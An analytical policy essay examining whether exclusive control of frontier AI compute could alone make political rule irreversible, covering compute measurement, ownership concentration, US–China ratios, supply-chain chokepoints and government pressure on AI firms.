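# Whether a monopoly over frontier AI compute could by itself make political rule irreversible

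## The claim and what it would take for it to be true

Today's artificial intelligence relies on computing power, or "compute", from specialized chips that companies install by the tens of thousands in data centers. Few firms can make the best chips, a handful of firms own most of them, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. A compute monopoly would go much further, giving one person, firm, government or alliance exclusive control of the newest chips and the ability to deny them to everyone else. The most far-reaching claim is that such a monopoly could by itself make political rule irreversible.

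The idea bears on two policy debates. Supporters of export controls hope that denying chips to a rival will keep a lead in AI in friendly hands. Opponents of global limits on AI point out that a body strong enough to police every large stock of chips would itself hold enormous power that whoever ran it might never give up.

### What AI chips do, and why they are easy to count

An AI chip is a processor that carries out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Training uses these chips to build a model by processing vast amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference runs the finished model to do things such as answer a question or write a program. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that one training run takes far more compute than one answer, but popular services give so many answers that inference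 already used most AI compute when the paper appeared. The leading developers reserve a larger share of their compute for building new models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

A would-be ruler would need compute for both training and inference. Training largely determines how capable the models are, and inference capacity limits how many copies can work at once on tasks such as reading intercepted messages or steering drones.

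Even the research half goes mostly to trial and error. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs that produce released models took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and 12% and 23% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. A follower who learns from the leader which ideas work might avoid much of that expense, though Denain and Wu found the evidence from three companies inconclusive.

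*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", unlike training data and the capabilities of models. A large fleet of chips is hard to hide because it uses so much power. OpenAI's had a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. A chip can only be in one place at a time, and its maker can refuse to sell it. By contrast, an employee can leave a company knowing an algorithm that the company also keeps, and datasets cost almost nothing to copy.

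The supply chain also has a few bottlenecks where someone could cut it. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces.

Governments may be able to count the chips, but it doesn't follow that any has done so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sets out to examine the technical feasibility that current policies assume but do not demonstrate. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that states could lose track of existing or new chips, or find that they cannot trust their own monitoring. A ruler who wanted exclusive control would face the same difficulty as a regulator, because both would have to find the chips before they could withhold them.

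### The claim in four conditions

The claim is that a party with exclusive control of frontier compute (the newest chips, in the quantities that the most capable models require) could use that control alone to make its rule irreversible. Irreversible here means that no realistic effort, internal or external, could undo that rule over an indefinite period.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, made a similar but much weaker claim in January 2025. He argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, he wrote, a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". His claim is weaker than the one above because it concerns one alliance's lead over a rival state, not a ruler's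 hold on a population, and because he called it unclear whether the lead would last.

For the full claim to be true, four things have to hold:

1. The monopoly is complete enough. Nobody outside it can gather enough compute to matter from older chips, smuggling, rented capacity or another manufacturer.
2. It lasts long enough. The holder stays ahead of more efficient algorithms, copied models and new factories until its rule is secure.
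3. It yields enough power over people. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, observes that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers, who limit its reach. AI would have to replace enough of them that their refusal no longer threatened the ruler.
4. No further ingredient is needed. If the ruler must also have a loyal army, a fleet of robots or a legal claim to office, then compute did not do it alone.

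The claim is easy to overrate because each condition can sound plausible even if all four together are unlikely. To use invented numbers, a reader who gives each of the first three conditions a 50% chance and the fourth a 20% chance would give the whole claim a 2.5% chance. Multiplying works only if the reader estimates each chance assuming the earlier conditions hold, which matters here because the conditions interact. For example, a ruler with AI police could send them to seize a rival's chips, so meeting the third condition can prolong the monopoly in the second.

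The words "by itself" set a demanding standard, because a compute monopoly would have to be sufficient to make political rule irreversible. A two-thirds majority in Hungary's parliament is sufficient to amend the constitution, because whoever has the votes needs nothing else. Compute is necessary for a frontier model but not sufficient. Anthropic's paper calls talent, data and algorithms "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient", but chips without engineers also produce nothing. Oil, which IAPS compares with compute, was a major contributing advantage for the Allies in the Second World War, though Germany and Japan fought on for years with too little of it.

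Most arguments for the importance of compute are that it is necessary or a large advantage. They may be right without showing that a monopoly over frontier AI compute would be enough by itself to make political rule irreversible. Anthropic's paper itself says that "intelligence alone is not sufficient" even for leadership among states, since a country with slightly weaker models could get ahead by putting them to use faster.

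### How long is "irreversible"?

People use the word for very different spans of time, and it helps to fix in advance what observation would prove them wrong.

| Grade | What the rule survives | What would count as reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Several elections, protests or plots | The ruler or ruling party loses office and opponents govern |
| A generation | The working lives of its founders | Heirs or opponents take apart the institutions that kept the founders in place |
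| Indefinitely | Every realistic effort, with no end date | Removal at any date, however late |

Hungary is a recent case of rule that took years to reverse. Viktor Orbán governed for 16 years and rewrote the constitution, then lost power in 2026. His removal did not by itself undo the system he had built. Szelényi (2026), in *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains*, pointed out in June that many loyalists, including the country's president, still held their posts. By August the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, was using a constitutional majority to dismantle the institutional foundations of Orbán's system, as OSW's *Magyar’s first 100 days in office* (2026) reported. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary’s New Government Doing?*, found in September that this work was moving ahead despite some stumbles.

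Rule that lasts until the ruler's death can still be reversed afterward. Francisco Franco ruled Spain from 1939 until he died in 1975, and the country held free elections within two years.

The indefinite grade is hard to assess because nobody can observe an indefinite period, so the evidence has to concern how rule ends. The philosopher William MacAskill lists the ways in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a Forethought essay on whether present events can shape the very distant future. Rulers die, and they cannot fix the next generation's values or build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after they are gone. They also make mistakes and face rebellions, foreign rivals and technologies they did not foresee. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove each of these threats to a regime, for instance by training a system to enforce a constitution and keeping copies of that system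 in many places. Calling a regime irreversible means claiming that something has removed all of them, and if even one remains, there is good reason to choose a lower grade.

The same essay distinguishes "lock-in" from "persistent path-dependence". "Lock-in" suggests a state that society cannot leave. MacAskill finds this too narrow because, in some of the central cases, the people in power could change course but never do. An event causes persistent path-dependence if it could easily have gone differently, its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole future, and it predictably changes how good that future is. MacAskill's preferred definition of lock-in, from the paper *AGI and Lock-in*, is a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp boundary between the two.

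MacAskill gives the example of either the United States or China becoming dominant after the arrival of superintelligent AI. The winner's form of government might change dramatically over the centuries, yet which country won could still matter forever. Similarly, the holder of a compute monopoly could rule for fifteen years, fall, and leave behind borders, laws and AI systems that permanently shape what follows. That would be persistent path-dependence without irreversible rule. MacAskill's conclusion that persistent effects are "reasonably likely" this century therefore supports the claim less than it first appears to, especially as the essay focuses more on whether values persist than on whether any particular regime does.

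### Threshold or decay

Behind most disagreements about compute lie two pictures of how a lead behaves.

In the first, there is a sharp threshold of advantage. Below it the lead shrinks, and above it the lead grows by itself, because better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Anthropic's paper describes such a mechanism: more compute allows more experiments, the experiments lead to better algorithms, and the models increasingly do the research themselves. MacAskill has a political version called "lock-in escape velocity", in which a world government secures itself for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure 40 more. This depends on each period being long enough to secure a longer one. If 10 secure years led to only 5 more, those to two and a half, and so on, the total would never pass 20.

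In the second picture, the advantage decays. Rivals copy models, hire away staff, find cheaper methods and build their own factories. The leader keeps its monopoly only by continually renewing its advantage, and it never reaches a point where it can stop.

Amodei makes the threshold argument in his essay, but he also guesses that better algorithms and similar advances make a given level of AI about four times cheaper to train each year, which helps followers too. Anthropic speaks of "locking in" a lead, but it means a lead of 12 to 24 months, and it rejects the image of a race with a finish line.

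Measurements of the current gap look more like decay. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models whose trained parameters anyone can download with the best closed models on public sale. For each open model, it counted the days between a closed model first reaching the same score and the open model's release. The lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo was an outlier at 175. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

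If a lead had begun to compound, the gap should widen steadily, and these figures show no such trend. They are weaker evidence about what would happen under a monopoly, because laboratories may have stronger models that they keep private, and the followers in Raschka's comparison could all still get chips.

### Two ways to misjudge the claim

Ownership of AI compute is very concentrated but not exclusive. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. These companies compete with each other, the largest of them (Google) has about a quarter of the world total, and four of the five rent chips out to other companies. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad, yet China still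 produced an open model that trails the frontier by three months.

Suppose one owner held 95% of AI compute. The remaining 5% would still be substantial. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to roughly 20 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip that serves as the standard unit. Five percent of that is a million H100s, which Epoch AI estimates would let a laboratory carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. It is unclear from the 95% share alone whether a million H100s would be enough to resist a ruler with nineteen times as many.

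The second mistake is to read "hard to remove" as "permanent". In August 2025, MacAskill's essay listed Hungary among the countries whose leaders had succeeded in entrenching and extending their power. This was correct at the grade of years, and MacAskill claimed no more than that. Nine months later Hungary had a new prime minister, so reading "entrenched" as "permanent" would have been wrong. The case is only limited reassurance, because Orbán still had to win elections and still depended on people to run the state. A ruler who met the third condition would be free of at least that dependence on people.

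## How to measure who holds the world's AI compute

The first condition for the claim is that the monopoly be complete enough, and checking this requires measuring who holds how much compute. That means choosing a unit, defining "holding", and deciding how to judge concentration from the shares. Depending on these choices, the United States has 6 to 15 times as much AI compute as China.

### Choosing a unit

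Counting chips can mislead because new chips do far more work than old ones. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, grew at very different rates in 2025 depending on the unit used. By Epoch AI's estimates, the number of chips it had running doubled during the year, from about 250,000 to 497,000. The power capacity of its data centers grew by a factor of 2.4, from 360 to 850 megawatts. Its computing power more than tripled, to the equivalent of 781,000 Nvidia H100s.

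The last of these figures is in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI calculates it by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's maximum speed relative to an H100, measured in 8-bit operations (simple calculations on low-precision numbers) per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

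The H100e conversion compares chips' specifications, but real workloads depend on other things too. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where calculating speed is usually the bottleneck. Inference often depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processors. H100e alone would therefore be a misleading measure of someone's capacity to run a huge number of AI agents. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index of inference capacity that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

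Power is a useful unit because companies disclose it, but compute per megawatt varies by chip. A megawatt of Amazon's Trainium2 chips provides about 750 H100 equivalents, and a megawatt of Google's recent chips about 1,000, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Power figures for the same building can also differ by a factor of about two, depending on whether they cover only the chips or the whole data center.

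H100e is the best default measure of who holds the world's compute, because it covers every major type of chip and most published data use it. Memory bandwidth is a good second measure, especially for China.

### Choosing what counts as holding

Colossus 1 is a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built it to develop its own models. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic, a competitor. The chips are in the United States, SpaceX owns them, Anthropic uses them, and the American government has legal authority over all of it. Each of these is a reasonable answer to who holds Colossus 1.

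Who counts as holding compute depends on the kind of power in question. The user decides which models the chips train and run, at least until the lease ends. The owner can decline to renew the lease. A government can forbid a sale or a rental, and it can also send the police if the data center is on its territory.

The data are much better for some of these than for others, and they are weakest for location. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI had identified more than 60 very large sites by July 2026, and that three of the top 60 were in China. Those sites, some of them still under construction, had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100 equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, so a map of them leaves out most of that compute.

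Nobody publishes a count of AI chips by which government has authority over them, and such a count could change overnight without any chips moving. In early 2026, US export rules still allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced American chips in other countries. The Commerce Department has since issued a regulation to restrict that access (Kurland, 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). The regulation extended the American government's authority over who could use those chips without changing their location or ownership.

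Ownership is the best documented measure of who holds AI compute, but it takes some care to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Some data centers have several owners, and Epoch AI informally assigns these to the technology company involved. Its China category covers companies based there, which is different from ownership by the Chinese state.

A calculation can easily mix different bases, such as who owns the chips and who uses them. For example, adding OpenAI's compute to Microsoft's counts many chips twice, because OpenAI rents a large part of its compute from Microsoft.

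### How Epoch AI builds its estimates

There is no public register of AI chips. Epoch AI uses sales to work out how many exist, divides them among owners, and separately estimates how much compute the leading developers use.

The sales estimates start with what chipmakers report to investors. The researchers divide revenue from AI chips by an average price to estimate the number of chips sold, then compare the result with analysts' estimates and any totals the companies disclose. The data cover Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei. A chipmaker records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers, so weeks or months can pass before the chips are in use.

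Dividing the chips among owners takes more judgment. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue, but it does not say how much each one buys. Epoch AI uses estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, which together suggest that Microsoft provided about 21% of that revenue in 2024 and Meta about 11%. It then checks these shares against what the companies spend on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending. That seemed wrong when Meta was investing heavily in AI, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%.

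Large customers also pay less per chip. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar buys them (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips as it would at the average price. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, this adds 3% to 6% to their chip counts.

The other owners' holdings are simpler to estimate. Epoch AI counts the chips Google and Amazon design as their own, and assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group. It estimates xAI's holdings from the capacity of its data centers, and CoreWeave's mainly from the company's disclosures.

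The best evidence on users of compute is OpenAI's own figure of 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI adjusts this figure for rounding and for a 10% chance that it covers whole facilities, including cooling, and not just computing equipment. It then assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling a few months earlier, which gives 1.74 million H100e. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending gives a similar total of 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000.

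The figure for Anthropic is less reliable. It comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if Anthropic's chips were cheaper or if most of its growth came late in the year. Still, a rival's memo to investors is not neutral evidence, and Epoch AI allows for a larger error in this estimate.

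Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulations to estimate the size of the errors. A computer picks a value for each uncertain input from its plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times (10,000 for CoreWeave). Epoch AI reports the median as its central estimate and the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of a 90% interval.

Some intervals are much wider than others. CoreWeave discloses so much that the interval for its total, including chips waiting for installation, is 811,000 to 866,000 H100e. The interval for Google DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google does not say how it divides its chips between this AI laboratory and its other businesses.

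A ranking can be reliable even when two companies' intervals overlap, because the same error can affect both estimates. If Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, it has overestimated both Microsoft's and Meta's holdings, and Microsoft would still be ahead. The intervals cover only the uncertainties that the researchers included in the model, and some published figures have no interval.

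### Owners, users and growth

The five American technology companies that own the most AI compute increased their share of the world's total from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. An Epoch AI newsletter gives their share as about two thirds, up from roughly 60%. Since two figures from the same research group differ by four or five points, there is good reason not to base an argument on differences that small.

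Compute looks much more dispersed when it is counted by user. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers in December 2025. The last column divides each median by 16 million H100e, a rough estimate of all the AI compute in operation at the time. SpaceXAI is the new name for xAI.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 10.9% |
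| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.8% |

The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the total. This fits Epoch AI's conclusion in May 2026, based on more tentative figures, that the five probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers and to running open-weight models, generating images and video, and choosing posts and advertisements on social media.

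The total of 16 million is uncertain. Epoch AI derives it from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, assuming that installation takes three months. If it took six, only about 12 million would have been running, and the five developers' share would be 51%. Their share is likely under half, but that depends on the installation time.

All these shares are fractions of a fast-growing total. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in January 2026, and Epoch AI had raised the figure to about 20 million by spring. Measured in H100e, the installed base tripled during 2025, so a company that owned every AI chip in the world on January 1 of that year and bought none afterward would have owned only a third of the total computing power by the end of December. Exclusive control over existing chips therefore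 soon loses much of its value without control over new ones.

Recent purchases are a better guide than total holdings to where ownership is heading. In the quarter ending January 2026, the big five accounted for slightly over half of Nvidia's data center revenue, which Epoch AI judges to be a smaller share than earlier in 2025. Nvidia said its other customers had led the growth. These figures leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which are a large part of both companies' fleets.

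Use of AI compute may be concentrating faster than ownership. OpenAI's compute grew about 17 times in two years. In May 2026, Epoch AI considered a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled it every year while the world total tripled. Their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI called this a naive illustration and explained why the trend would be hard to sustain. Once the two companies were using most of the world's chips, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry quadrupled its total, and the industry was already spending close to $1 trillion a year.

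### The United States and China

Most public arguments about compute compare the United States and China, usually with a single ratio. Epoch AI's ownership figures imply a US lead of about 15 to 1 at the end of 2025. The five big American companies, plus xAI and CoreWeave, owned the equivalent of 15.7 million H100 chips, while Chinese companies owned the equivalent of just over a million.

The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Including them lowers the ratio of American to Chinese compute to 12 to 1 if smuggling was at the low end of that range, and to 6 to 1 if it was at the high end.

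The researchers Pilz and Khan used several methods to calculate the ratio of American to Chinese AI compute in their December 2026 projections. It is 11 to 1 by chip location, about 10 to 1 between the five largest developers in each country, and 8.1 to 1 by user nationality. The American lead is smaller by nationality than by location, as one would expect when Chinese companies rent chips abroad.

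Pilz and Khan put the ratio at only 6.2 to 1 when measured by memory bandwidth, probably because of how Nvidia designed its chips for China. To comply with export rules, Nvidia drastically reduced the calculating speed of its H20 chip but left it with plenty of memory bandwidth. Such a chip has a low H100e figure but is considerably more useful for inference than that figure suggests.

Other estimates fall within the same range. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives the United States a 9 to 1 advantage. Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, in the Hoover Institution's magazine *Freedom Frequency*, puts it at roughly 7 to 1. Both could be correct, because a change of unit or basis is enough to explain the difference. A ratio is almost useless for judging a monopoly unless its unit, basis and date are given.

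Ratios can also make differences look larger or smaller than they are. At 11 to 1, the United States has 92% of the two countries' combined compute and China has 8%. At 6.2 to 1, the shares are 86% and 14%. The American share is nearly the same in both cases, but China's is two thirds higher in the second. China's share is the important one for judging a monopoly, because a monopolist has to leave its rivals with too little compute to matter.

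### Calculating concentration

Competition authorities summarize a market with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Squaring each firm's percentage share gives large firms much more weight than small ones. A market held by a single firm scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split equally among a hundred firms scores 100. American authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

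The table applies this to the owners of AI compute at the end of 2025, using rounded estimates and a world total of 20 million H100e.

| Owner | H100e | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25.0% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 million | 5.0% | 25 |
| Five together | 14.25 million | 71.25% | 1,239 |

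The shares add up to the 71% that Epoch AI reports. The other owners hold nearly 29% between them but add little to the index. If they were all tiny, they would add almost nothing. If each were as large as CoreWeave, which is probably the sixth-largest owner with 4.3%, they would add about 120 points. The index by company is therefore between about 1,240 and 1,360.

Errors in the estimated holdings matter about as much. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own chips provide almost 4 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Going from the low end to the high end, with everyone else's holdings unchanged, raises the five companies' contribution from about 1,130 to about 1,300, which is still well below 1,800.

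Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. For owners of AI compute, that number is seven or eight, far from the one that would indicate a monopoly. Still, a single large merger could push the index past the official threshold for a "highly concentrated" market. A merger adds twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares, so combining Google and Microsoft would add 875 points and bring the index above 2,100. The label is meant to flag risks to prices and competition, and a market can meet the threshold while several powerful rivals remain.

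Compute is even further from monopoly when measured by use. The five developers in the earlier table contribute only about 325 points. If users as large as OpenAI used all the remaining compute, the total would still be just under 1,000.

Counting only those five developers would make compute look much more concentrated. Their shares of the five's combined compute use range from 10% to 28%, which gives an index of about 2,220. But the index for five firms is at least 2,000, even when their shares are equal, so most of that result comes from counting only five.

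The index is much higher when owners are grouped by country. The five big American companies together hold 71%, which contributes 71², or 5,041, before anyone else is counted. Adding xAI and CoreWeave raises the American share to 78% and the index to about 6,150, including a small contribution from China. Nobody has a full breakdown of the remaining owners by nationality. If all those outside China were American, the index would be about 9,050. The true figure must be lower, because Nvidia earned 15% of its 2025 data center revenue from projects to build up AI in other countries, including Canada, France and the United Kingdom.

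The United States is much closer to a monopoly than any company is, but that calculation treats Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and their American competitors as one owner. The figure would measure a single party's control only if they all acted together. Even then, and without counting smuggled or rented chips, Chinese companies would have about a million H100e, roughly as much as Meta's AI laboratory was using at the end of 2025.

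## Who could turn a large share into exclusive control

A would-be monopolist would have to control the firms that make new chips as well as the data centers that run existing ones. Those firms are in several countries, and some of them have no real competitor.

### The chokepoints

Engineers design an AI chip with specialized software. A factory prints the design on silicon with lithography machines, and a packaging plant joins the chip to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly. The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses figures from July 2026 to compare concentration along this chain on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, where a market with a single supplier scores 10,000.

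| Step | Leading share | Index | Main location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three firms, 74% | 2,030 | United States |
| AI chips | Nvidia, 86% | no figure | United States |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | Netherlands |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan, 92% | no figure | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three firms, 57% | 4,174 | South Korea, United States |
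| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | Taiwan |
| Gallium, a metal used in chipmaking | China, 99% | 9,804 | China |
| Cloud services | Three firms, 63% | 1,410 | United States |

The 92% for Taiwan comes from 2021 research, though it is close to the more recent estimate for TSMC alone. Nvidia's 86% can't be a share of all AI computing power, because Google's own chips provide about a fifth of that.

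Electricity has no comparable index because the constraint is how long it takes to get. Akimitsu reports that a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection. Developers can avoid the queue by installing gas turbines on site. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, estimates that a large data center takes about 24 months to go from approval to running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. A government can favor some projects at home by deciding who gets power first, but it has no such control over data centers abroad.

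A chokepoint gives its holder a veto, which is much less than control. If ASML stopped selling its machines, eventually nobody could build another leading-edge chip factory, but ASML has no AI chips or models of its own. Nvidia can turn away customers, but it can't produce a chip without TSMC and at least one of the three memory makers. Anyone who tried to use one chokepoint to take all the compute would give the holders of the others a strong reason to cut them off.

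Even a cheap input can be a chokepoint. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that a large price rise would hardly matter, as Akimitsu points out, but a factory that needs gallium and can't get any has to stop. China began requiring export licenses for gallium in 2023 and banned its sale to the United States in 2024. This chokepoint looks breakable, because Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of the gallium dissolved in it, so they could add recovery equipment to existing plants. There is no similar shortcut to building a competitor to ASML.

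A monopolist that depends on a chokepoint someone else controls must get that party to cooperate, coerce it, or build a replacement at home. Building a replacement is slow even for a rich state. China has spent more than $150 billion on its AI supply chain since 2014, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that its 2025 output of AI chips was 1% to 4% of America's.

### One company

A company's main tools are money and contracts. It could buy its rivals, sign exclusive deals with suppliers, or, if it designs chips, stop selling them and keep them all. Nvidia is the best placed to keep its chips for itself, but it would give up most of its revenue, Google and Amazon would still have their own chips, and TSMC would have a strong incentive to offer Nvidia's former customers another design. Suppliers generally don't want to depend on a single buyer who can dictate the price.

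Competition authorities can block mergers, but the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, notes that companies can also gain market power by hiring a rival's staff or forming partnerships too small to require notification. A company's greatest weakness is that all its data centers stand on some government's territory. A firm that came close to exclusive control would be an obvious target for regulation, breakup or seizure, and it would have no police or army to resist with.

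### One government commanding its companies

The American government has by far the strongest starting position because companies based in the United States own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. Its export controls also reach some foreign products made with American technology. The Defense Production Act lets it compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national defense. It would still depend on Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory, and it would need American companies to obey.

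A 2026 dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence of how far the U.S. government can press AI companies. This account comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Department of War (the Pentagon) wanted to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

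Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal designation followed in early March and was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

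Hegseth's announcement could have been used to deny Anthropic compute. Anthropic rents nearly all of its chips, and several of the companies it rents from, including Amazon and Google, also sell to the military. Taken literally, his order would have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In August, District Judge Lin found that the law on supply-chain risks gave Hegseth no power to impose such a boycott, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

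A second court sided with the government on September 25, when a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold Anthropic's exclusion from the department's supply chain, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Both rulings can stand because the designations rest on different laws. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree.

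Supporters of the government think the company is the one overreaching. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

Hegseth's unfulfilled threat to compel Anthropic is the part of the dispute that matters most for a compute monopoly. He excluded the company instead, so neither court had to decide whether he could have compelled it. Exclusion is a poor way to gather AI capacity, because the government loses a supplier and the supplier keeps its models. A ruler seeking exclusive control would need to successfully compel every large owner of chips. The courts might be less of an obstacle in wartime. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial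 harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict.

The court record also shows that a developer can do little once it has handed over a model. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it had no technical means to alter the deployed model or shut it down. Its restrictions existed only in the contract. A government that already had the chips and a copy of the model could ignore the company's objections. The company could still withhold the next model, which would give it more leverage the faster AI was improving.

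### An alliance

The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together have nearly every step in the table except gallium. If they agreed on whom to supply, no outsider could buy the newest chips legally. Belfield (2024) proposes such a scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries that regulate frontier AI to an agreed standard could import advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only 1 to 3 manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the nuclear-related goods that governments already control.

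Belfield also proposes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. It would begin with a pilot, grow in stages, and eventually absorb the remaining projects. If it absorbed them, it would be closer to a compute monopoly than anything that exists today.

An alliance's main weakness is that its members can leave. Any member that controls a chokepoint could sell to outsiders or refuse to supply the rest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call allied governments' worries about American reliability "understandable" and report that France and the United Arab Emirates are already pursuing a joint data center venture worth more than $30 billion. An alliance also consists of several governments, which may agree to deny chips to China without agreeing that one of them should have permanent power over the others.

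### A small group inside any of these

A few people at the top of a company, government or joint project could gain control of its compute without buying or conquering anything. They would need their subordinates' cooperation, and either the authority to give orders or the passwords and cryptographic keys to control the compute directly.

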